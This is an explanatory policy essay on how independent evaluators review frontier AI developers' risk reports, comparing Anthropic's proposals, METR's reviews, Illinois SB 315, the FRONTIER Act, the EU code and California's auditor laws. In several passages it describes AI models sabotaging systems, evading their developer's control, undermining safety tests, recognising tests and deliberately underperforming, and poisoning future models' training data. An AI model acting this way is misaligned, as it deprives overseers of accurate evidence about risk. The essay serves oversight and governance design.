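# Independent evaluators of AI developers' risk reports: qualifications, independence and public disagreement

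## What a risk report is and what an independent evaluator is asked to do

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. A risk report is a periodic document in which one of them makes a case for how likely its models are, with its safeguards in place, to contribute to death, injury or damage on a very large scale. An independent evaluator is an outside person or body that forms its own judgement of that risk. Under several proposals, the developer would give its report to an evaluator, and the evaluator would state in a published review whether it disagrees.

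The practice is new. In October 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of harmful autonomous action by the company's deployed models to be very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for obligations the company might later place on itself, and published two reviews alongside it, one internal and one by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts.

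### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework contains the rules a developer sets for itself. Despite its name, the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June 2026 is a set of proposals for legislators, not a safety framework in this sense. It would require a developer's safety framework to state at least which models it applies to, how the developer evaluates each catastrophic risk, which corporate officer is responsible for implementing it, and how the company may change it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, also has headings for qualified testing teams, monitoring after release and assigning responsibility.

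Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, centers on a table of capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one calls for. One threshold covers automated research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause.

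A system card accompanies one model at release. In it the developer summarises how it tested the model, what the tests found, and how the model behaves. A risk report has a wider subject. In the first one under its current policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, the company assessed its activities as a whole, including models that it runs only internally, and examined its security and its safeguards as well as the models. It then gave a rating for each of four dangers:

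- Sabotage by an AI model: "very low but not negligible".
- Automated research and development: "very low".
- Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon: "very low but not negligible".
- Help with novel weapons of that kind: low, with substantial uncertainty.

Each rating is the conclusion of an argument. For example, Anthropic rates the risk of sabotage, which it defines as a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, or with decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic starts with what earlier models and the incentives in training would lead one to expect. It adds that its tests found no dangerous, coherent goals in Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. To defend these tests, it argues that the model could not have undermined them and has limited ability to reason unobserved or manage long tasks. It then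 describes its monitoring and security, and examines eight routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models, before giving its rating.

No formula turns those steps into a rating of "very low". In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (models acting on goals their makers did not intend) to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company did so because of recent incidents in cybersecurity testing, but added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. So the same evidence could support either rating, and the company had to choose between them.

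### Why a self-assessment is hard to check

Most of the information that would settle such a choice is internal to the company, such as how staff use the models, what the monitoring detects and how the security controls work. Companies leave some of it out of the public version. In the February report, Anthropic redacted even the title of one appendix. Companies have legitimate reasons for this, since a full account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it, and training methods are trade secrets.

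In its June proposal, Anthropic set a sensible test for redaction. A reader of only the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar overall conclusion to someone who has seen everything. METR later compared the public and private versions of the August report, together with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's development of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR hedged its own estimate heavily, but on this point the report seems to have failed the test. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, replied "We redacted a lot"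 and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

The secrecy matters more because Anthropic writes the report itself and has a large stake in its conclusions. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own experts gather the evidence and draft the report, and its chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. In February Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment passed a cost-benefit test for society, and by November it was preparing what Boston 25 News described as possibly the largest stock-market flotation ever.

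None of this shows that the reports are dishonest, and there is some evidence that they are unusually frank. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the August edition with disclosing alarming things that the company had no duty to reveal. But he was reassured only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

Risk reports can also be wrong through honest error. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons, and in its February report it listed them among its protections. In August it disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not run on the platforms through which outside contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had that access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic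 searched the transcripts afterwards, found no clearly concerning misuse and thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. It still raised its February risk rating from very low to low, because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

### Testing, compliance audit and risk review

An outsider can do three different jobs here, and people often run them together under the word "audit".

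Testing a model means running tasks or attacks against it to learn what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law, or its own safety framework, told it to do. Anthropic has committed to commissioning one roughly every year, and its policy limits the audit to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In a risk review, an outside evaluator judges whether the developer's conclusion about the level of risk is right and well supported, as METR (2026) did for the February report's section on automated research.

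The contractor episode shows how much these roles differ in what they can detect. A tester attacking the classifiers through Anthropic's ordinary products would have found them switched on. An auditor with a procedural checklist could have confirmed that the February report appeared, described its safeguards and marked its redactions. Only a risk reviewer would have had a reason to ask which traffic the classifiers did not cover, and even then the answer would have come from staff who had apparently not noticed the gap. A reviewer who works only from documents and interviews can therefore miss the same problems the developer missed.

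The industry has its own way of dividing the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, set it out in Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes what member firms do or have considered and does not claim to prescribe standards. The Forum distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation.** The outsider checks the developer's own assessment. This can mean re-running tests (replication), asking whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure (methodology review), or following the whole chain of reasoning from evidence to safety claim (holistic review).
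- **Robustness.** The outsider brings different methods, either through open-ended testing of its own design or by attacking the safeguards as a malicious user would.
- **Supplementation.** The outsider lends the developer expertise or extra hands, for example biosecurity specialists who help to design a test.

Supplementation is useful, but it helps the developer rather than acting as a check on it. The other two functions correspond fairly well to the three jobs.

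| Job | Question | Nearest category in the Forum's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Replication, open-ended testing, adversarial testing |
| Compliance audit | Did the developer follow the law and its own rules? | Mostly outside the scheme; confirmation can include checks against internal requirements |
| Risk review | Is the stated level of risk right and well supported? | Holistic review, with methodology review in support |

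The Forum expressly excluded regulatory compliance from its account, but its description of holistic review closely matches the job of evaluating a risk report. The reviewer looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The Forum's examples include treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, citing only the helpful data, reasoning in a circle, and underestimating adversaries. It also warned that documents describe safeguards as designed, which may differ from how they operate in practice. It gave this warning in August 2025, when the contractor gap had existed for about three months and nobody had reported it.

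The Forum describes assessments that developers choose to arrange "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results. The proposals for mandatory review take that choice away from developers.

### What Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require

The Advanced AI Framework contains the fullest version of the duty. It would apply only to companies that develop models whose training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. A company must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might work better than one based on computing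 power.

Covered developers would have to assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape their developers' control, and the automation of research where it could speed up or worsen the other three. Anthropic's February report had two categories for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyber operations, so it would not have met the proposed standard.

At least every six months, the developer would publish a risk report covering all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. For each of the four risks, the report would describe the relevant capabilities, how they might lead to harm, the safeguards against each of those harms, and the risk that remains. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the proposals, notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards.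 The proposals would add the regular risk reports and the independent evaluators.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to begin regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. That evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review addressing:

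- **Adequacy of information:** whether the report contains enough to assess the risks.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning is sound.
- **Redactions:** whether the cuts in the public version were appropriate, and whether they were material, meaning large enough to change a reader's conclusion.
- **Disagreement:** whether the evaluator disputes any key claim, above all the overall level of each risk.

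These questions can have different answers for the same document, and a single overall rating would not show the difference. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but they wrote that, on the original report's evidence alone, they would likely have disagreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low.

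Of the three jobs, the evaluator would do the risk review and some testing, because Anthropic also wants it to examine the models and make its own assessment. The developer would be mainly responsible for the third, compliance. It would certify each year that it had followed its safety framework and would face penalties for material misrepresentation.

Evaluators could not disclose confidential matters such as intellectual property, national security information, or a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise, developers should "generally" not restrict what evaluators publish, and Anthropic explicitly says this includes criticism of how the developer behaved during the review. This is a strong provision, but it protects evaluators' freedom to publish their conclusions better than their freedom to publish the reasons for them. METR could say publicly that the August report understated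 the pace of progress, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its own estimates.

Anthropic wrote this proposal and would be regulated by it. The list of review topics closely follows the one in Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, so a law modelled on the proposal would probably require less change from Anthropic than from a rival that has never published a risk report. The proposal does go further than Anthropic's existing commitments. The company's policy requires a full external review only when a report both covers models past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, asks for one.

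Anthropic's interest became an issue in October 2026, when a draft bill it had been showing to members of Congress leaked. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the June proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it read like business interests winning out over safety. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than a competing House bill. Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the company's head of federal affairs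 promised separate proposals on evaluators "soon" and said the company was still working out how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

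## Writing the legal duty: who must be reviewed, on what question and how often

Illinois became the first state to require an outside audit of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the earlier laws of California and New York. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring the largest developers to have both an auditor check that they followed their precautions and a licensed evaluator judge whether those precautions are good enough.

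A law requiring independent review must specify which developers it covers, what question the evaluator must answer, how often reviews take place, and what the public gets to read. The question matters most, because even a careful evaluator who is given the wrong one can finish a review without examining what is dangerous.

### What each kind of review would miss

Under its safety framework, a hypothetical developer adds strict safeguards to any model that scores 80% or more on a test of bioweapons knowledge. Its newest model scores 74%, so the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. The company also promises in the framework that staff will investigate every alert from the monitoring system within 24 hours, but a backlog has built up and staff take three weeks to get to many of them.

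A compliance auditor would probably catch the backlog by comparing timestamps in a sample of alerts, and she would report it as a material deviation. She would also confirm that the company ran the bioweapons test, that the score was 74% and that the right executive approved the release. But suppose specialists now believe that a model scoring 60% could give an amateur serious help. Raising that would fall outside her task, because the company followed its rule, even though the rule was bad.

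A risk reviewer would first ask why the company drew the line at 80%. He would then ask whether the test covers what an amateur lacks, and whether staff tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. He might well conclude that the risk is higher than the company claims. But if he works from documents and interviews, he will read that staff investigate alerts within 24 hours and may build that into his estimate without opening the logs, which he has no particular reason to do.

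Compliance audits also influence how companies write their rules. If a law punishes a developer for breaking its own framework but lets the developer decide what goes in it, the easiest way to comply is to promise little. It is hard to show that a company broke a promise to investigate alerts "in a timely manner." A risk review encourages more specific promises, because a vague one gives the reviewer little reason to lower his estimate of the risk.

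The main argument for compliance audits is that two competent auditors should reach the same answer, so a regulator can act on their findings and the developer cannot easily dismiss them as opinion. Competent risk reviewers may disagree, as they could over the rating in Anthropic's August report. For the most capable models, though, compliance audits seem to have the more serious weakness, because a developer can pass every audit for years by following a weak rule.

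### Illinois: an annual audit of compliance

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that SB 315 passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure in Anthropic's proposal. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

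The catastrophic risks in question are those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute materially to it in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
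- evading the control of its developer or user.

From 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties and the risks of models it uses internally. The legislature set no minimum threshold or safeguard, so a weak framework that covers all ten matters would seem to satisfy the law.

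The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Every year the developer must retain a third party to audit its compliance with this part of the act. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though the act does not name any. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

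The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. But it may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and it may restrict note-taking and copying. The right of access covers "materials", but the act does not expressly mention interviews with staff or use of the models. An auditor who wanted to check the alert backlog in the earlier example could demand the logs, but might have to negotiate to speak to the people who keep them.

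The auditor then writes a report containing:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior staff to run them and given those staff real authority;
- the personnel, methods and information used, and any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

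Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. If the state officials request access to the report, they also receive a redacted version. The act sets a deadline for publishing a finished audit but not for finishing it, so a developer that hired its first auditor in December 2028 could publish the result well into 2029.

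The audit may cover more than the word "compliance" suggests. It applies to every requirement in the same section of the act, including a ban on materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk. A determined auditor could argue that she must therefore check whether the company's claims about risk are true. But the ban has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and most disputes about the level of a risk would fall within it.

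A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, those maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. An auditor's finding can give him evidence that a developer broke a commitment, but the act gives no one the power to halt a model because of it.

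### The FRONTIER Act: whether the safeguards are good enough

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors on July 23, 2026. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill that day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and, for some provisions, to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. It was still in committee in early September. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

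The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Safety framework; annual compliance audit |
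| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over that period | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

The audit in the middle tier closely follows the Illinois one, with the same rules on payment and financial interests. It is narrower because it covers only compliance with the developer's own framework, but the auditor gets timely access to personnel and systems as well as documents. The government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation, which should keep companies from promising too little.

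In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the link to spending as a way to reach a handful of companies and spare startups. But the revenue test undermines that link, because the bill covers only companies that meet both tests. A laboratory that spent $15 billion on a model for its own use and earned $40 million would need neither an audit nor an evaluator, even though the bill covers risks from internal use and those risks would arise there. Anthropic's proposal avoids this problem by covering companies that meet either test.

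The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects to this restriction on the computing threshold. The restriction fits poorly with the bill's requirement that officials take account of advances in algorithms and hardware when setting a threshold. Those advances let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power, which is usually a reason to lower the threshold.

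#### The evaluator's question

In the top tier, an independent verification organization (IVO) assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

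This adds a further judgement to a risk review. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $5 billion a year. If the model's expected benefits are $20 billion a year, the risk is acceptable on a simple reading of the definition. It would still be acceptable if a $10 million safeguard could cut it tenfold, because the IVO recommends the corrective actions "necessary to achieve acceptable levels", and the developer has already reached those levels.

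The IVO could read the definition more strictly, and the regulations might require it to. Even then, specialists in biosecurity or AI control would have to forecast a model's economic and medical benefits, which they have no special ability to do. It would be better for the evaluator to state the level of risk and for public officials to decide whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's proposal keeps the evaluator closer to that role.

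#### Licences and reports

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs, under regulations due within 180 days of enactment. An applicant would submit a plan covering its testing methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. It would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and revenue, and audit its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Revocation would also be required if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also deal with who may act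 as an evaluator.

The licence gives an IVO legal protection. If a model it had assessed were involved in a catastrophe, the people harmed could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish it, with redactions, and send the government its response and the IVO's opinion. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments, for example after an incident.

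If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days. This rule usefully makes the evaluator responsible for its conclusions between reports. But only the regular reports must be published, so readers could go on relying on a favourable assessment for months after the IVO had told the government that it no longer held. A drafter could fix this by requiring the developer to publish a short notice of withdrawal.

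The start date is a larger uncertainty. The duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If officials are slow to write the rules, or no applicant satisfies them, nobody has to undergo an assessment.

#### Emergency powers and state laws

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can apply for an expedited hearing. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

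The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it. If an IVO finds safeguards inadequate but finds no imminent danger, the developer must answer the IVO's recommendations. The bill itself does not require the developer to carry them out, and leaves mandatory corrective action to the regulations.

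States could no longer adopt or enforce laws imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the fields of risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. This would probably end the Illinois audit, though one could argue that "new" excludes laws already in force. Illinois had planned for federal rules differently, by letting its agency designate an equivalent or stricter federal law that developers may follow instead of the state's.

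Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required a licensed IVO for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those IVOs would have audited compliance with transparency rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs answer a much harder question about far fewer companies.

### New York, the European Union and OpenAI's blueprint

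Earlier drafts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* included an audit, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law covers developers that make models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those with more than $500 million in revenue have fuller duties and must publish safety frameworks and reports on new models and disclose serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement. The state will be able to penalise a developer for what it publishes or fails to publish, but the law does not require an outsider to check the contents first.

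In the European Union, whether a developer must be reviewed depends first on its model. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models that pose systemic risk, which the EU's AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sign must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. These evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow security and confidentiality protocols. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they should have access to a model's internal activity, its step-by-step reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

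That is much deeper technical access than Illinois offers, but the evaluators have a different job, which is to test what a model can do. They do not have to say whether the developer's overall conclusion about risk is right, or whether the developer followed its own rules.

The code also has two exemptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe" to another that has already complied. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that similar safety depends on comparable benchmark results and on features such as architecture, and that a developer usually has such information only about its own models. The exemption will thus mostly benefit companies that release a series of similar models. The second applies when a developer has made reasonable efforts and cannot find a qualified evaluator. Like the FRONTIER Act's start date, it excuses developers while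 evaluators are scarce. Illinois has no such exemption, so its developers will have to find an auditor in 2028 even if few are available. This is harsher, but it gives companies a reason to help increase the supply of auditors.

OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 would have each developer retain its own auditor. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act do the same, although the federal IVOs would need a licence. None of these texts makes the alternative, review by the government itself, the main check.

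### Two developers under each regime

Thresholds are easier to judge with examples. Suppose Developer A earned $800 million last year and its largest model took 3×10^25 FLOP to train. Over the past three years, Developer B earned $6 billion, including $3 billion last year, and spent $12 billion on AI development. It has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP. Both operate in Illinois, New York and the EU, and both have signed the EU code. Suppose also that every proposal has become law and taken full effect, leaving aside for now that the federal bill would displace state audits.

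| Regime | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Published risk review, with some testing | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Annual compliance audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Transparency duties, but no outside review |
| EU Code of Practice | External model evaluation, unless exempt | The same |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Annual compliance audit, and an IVO assessment at least every six months |

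Developer A's revenue is irrelevant under all three American laws and bills based on 10^26 FLOP, because its model used less than a third of that compute. Later training counts toward the total, so the developer would enter the Illinois regime if it trained the same model with more than 7×10^25 additional FLOP. From 2028, it would then have 90 days before the audit duty began.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the same extra training might change very little. If Developer A had spent $900 million on AI over three years, it would be in the bottom tier and need no audit. If the bill displaced the Illinois law, it would remove the only American audit Developer A faced. The bill is stricter than the Illinois law for the largest developers, but it would leave some mid-sized ones with less scrutiny than they have now.

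Developer B is also close to the threshold. If its three-year revenue fell to $4.9 billion, it would still need the annual audit but would no longer need an IVO, even though its models would be no safer. The bill does make it hard to get below the threshold through accounting, because it includes affiliates' revenue and spending and counts AI spending however the company books it.

The either-or tests in Anthropic's proposal seem the better ones for a drafter to copy. But the law should include from the start the capability threshold that Anthropic treats as a possible later change, so that regulators can apply the duty to a developer with a dangerous model before the legislature meets again.

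The timetable needs a similar trigger. With annual audits, a lapse just after an audit period begins can stay private for more than a year, and the company may release its most dangerous model in the meantime. Reporting every six months shortens the delay. The FRONTIER Act's extra assessments after an incident or a substantial change to a model are probably more useful than a shorter interval, because they follow events that could change the reviewer's conclusions.

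### How a mandate can fail: New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if the tools have had an independent bias audit within the previous year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, much as a job applicant might. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

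The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. The law applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer used no such tool, decided that its tool fell outside the law, or ignored the law.

The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied largely on complaints and had received very few. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place.

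Frontier AI laws cover far fewer companies, which makes enforcement easier, but they have a similar weakness. Developers usually keep their training compute private, so an outsider may not know whether a developer with no published audit is exempt or in breach. Illinois partly solves this. From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and the agency will publish a list of those that have filed. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar register.

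A register still lists only the companies that come forward. The Illinois statement covers a company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, but the statute does not list computing power or revenue. A more useful rule would require every AI developer above a certain level of spending to file a statement each year that reports its largest training run and, if it believes it is exempt from audit, explains why. Officials could then question a doubtful claim without waiting for a complaint from someone who cannot see the evidence.

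Employees can often see it, and Illinois protects those who work on safety incidents and report violations. But someone in government also has to read what comes in. SB 315 requires the agency and the attorney general to review every incident report a developer submits, but gives them no equivalent duty to review the audits.

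## Qualifying evaluators and inspecting their work

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both require evaluators to be competent, but the field has no professional examination and few settled standards, so regulators still have to decide what counts as competence. They also have to check whether the evaluators who qualify do good work. California has gone furthest in defining competence. Regulators of financial auditing and medical devices have more experience with checking the work, because they have dealt with failures by qualified auditors for decades.

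### What an evaluator has to be able to do

Much of the technical work is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few tries. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts. A tester who runs it once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success. The evaluator also has to consider whether the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

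Evaluators who judge safeguards need to be good at attacking systems. They need to know how to get round a classifier and to ask which traffic it covers. Apparently nobody asked that about Anthropic's contractor platforms. Security is a separate specialism. Whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model depends on access controls, hardware and staff vetting, and a tester learns little about those by prompting the model.

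An evaluator also has to understand the threat being assessed. A virologist can tell whether a model's answer supplies the step where amateurs usually fail or only repeats a textbook. Someone who has run cyber operations knows how much work it takes to exploit a software flaw on a defended network after finding it. There is no older profession from which to recruit experts on loss of control, and many of the people who have thought hardest about it work for the developers.

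A risk report is an argument, so its reviewer must work out which premises support the conclusion and what happens to it if one of them is false. Anthropic's case for a very low risk of sabotage relied on tests that the model could, in principle, have undermined. The claim that the model was unable to undermine those tests deserves more of a reviewer's time than another benchmark score.

Few organisations can do all of this. METR acknowledged in one review that it lacked expertise in biology and cyber operations. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, reached a similar view in guidelines for policymakers. They listed privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the skills a proper evaluation needs,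 and wanted auditors to examine incentives inside the company too. Catastrophic risk is narrower but still spans several professions, so it makes more sense to assess whether a team is qualified for a particular review than whether an organisation is competent in general.

### Four ways to qualify an evaluator

| Method | What someone checks | What it screens out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identity, stated methods, agreement to follow rules | Anonymous or openly conflicted auditors | Cheap, but says little about skill |
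| Accreditation | Procedures and staff, against a written standard | Careless methods and poor records | Needs a settled standard, and can entrench old tests |
| Licensing | Fitness for the job, before work begins | Unskilled evaluators, if officials can recognise them | Expert officials, delay and fewer entrants |
| Government ratings | The quality of past reviews | Nobody directly; weak evaluators may lose work | Regular inspections, and enough past reviews to compare |

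Accreditation works well for testing laboratories. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditation body checks that a laboratory uses valid methods and competent staff, and sends assessors to watch some of the work. This suits tests whose correct procedure changes slowly, such as blood tests. But a standard for eliciting dangerous capabilities could be out of date within a year, and an evaluator that followed it would then underestimate what the newest models can do.

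Ratings avoid this problem because they are based on completed work. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council publishes the results of its annual inspections of the largest accounting firms. There would be far fewer AI reviews to inspect. An evaluator that did one of its four reviews badly in a year would score 75%, but four reviews are too few to show much. Ratings also depend on developers wanting a good evaluator. A developer looking for a lenient one might use the ratings to choose one with a low score, so a law would need to set a minimum rating.

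Licensing is the only method that keeps an unskilled evaluator from starting, provided the licensing office employs people who can recognize a skilled one. Otherwise, officials will judge applicants by what they can count, such as degrees, years of experience and pages of procedure.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Mondaq describes California as the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. The laws create a compulsory register of auditors and a voluntary, more selective designation for independent verification organizations.

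#### AB 1405: registration

The text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" on or after January 1, 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. Applicants must supply their contact details, any certifications, the laws under which they audit, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that cites the standards they apply. They do not have to pass a skills test. The agency must state on the registry that registration is not an endorsement.

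The rules that apply after registration are stricter:

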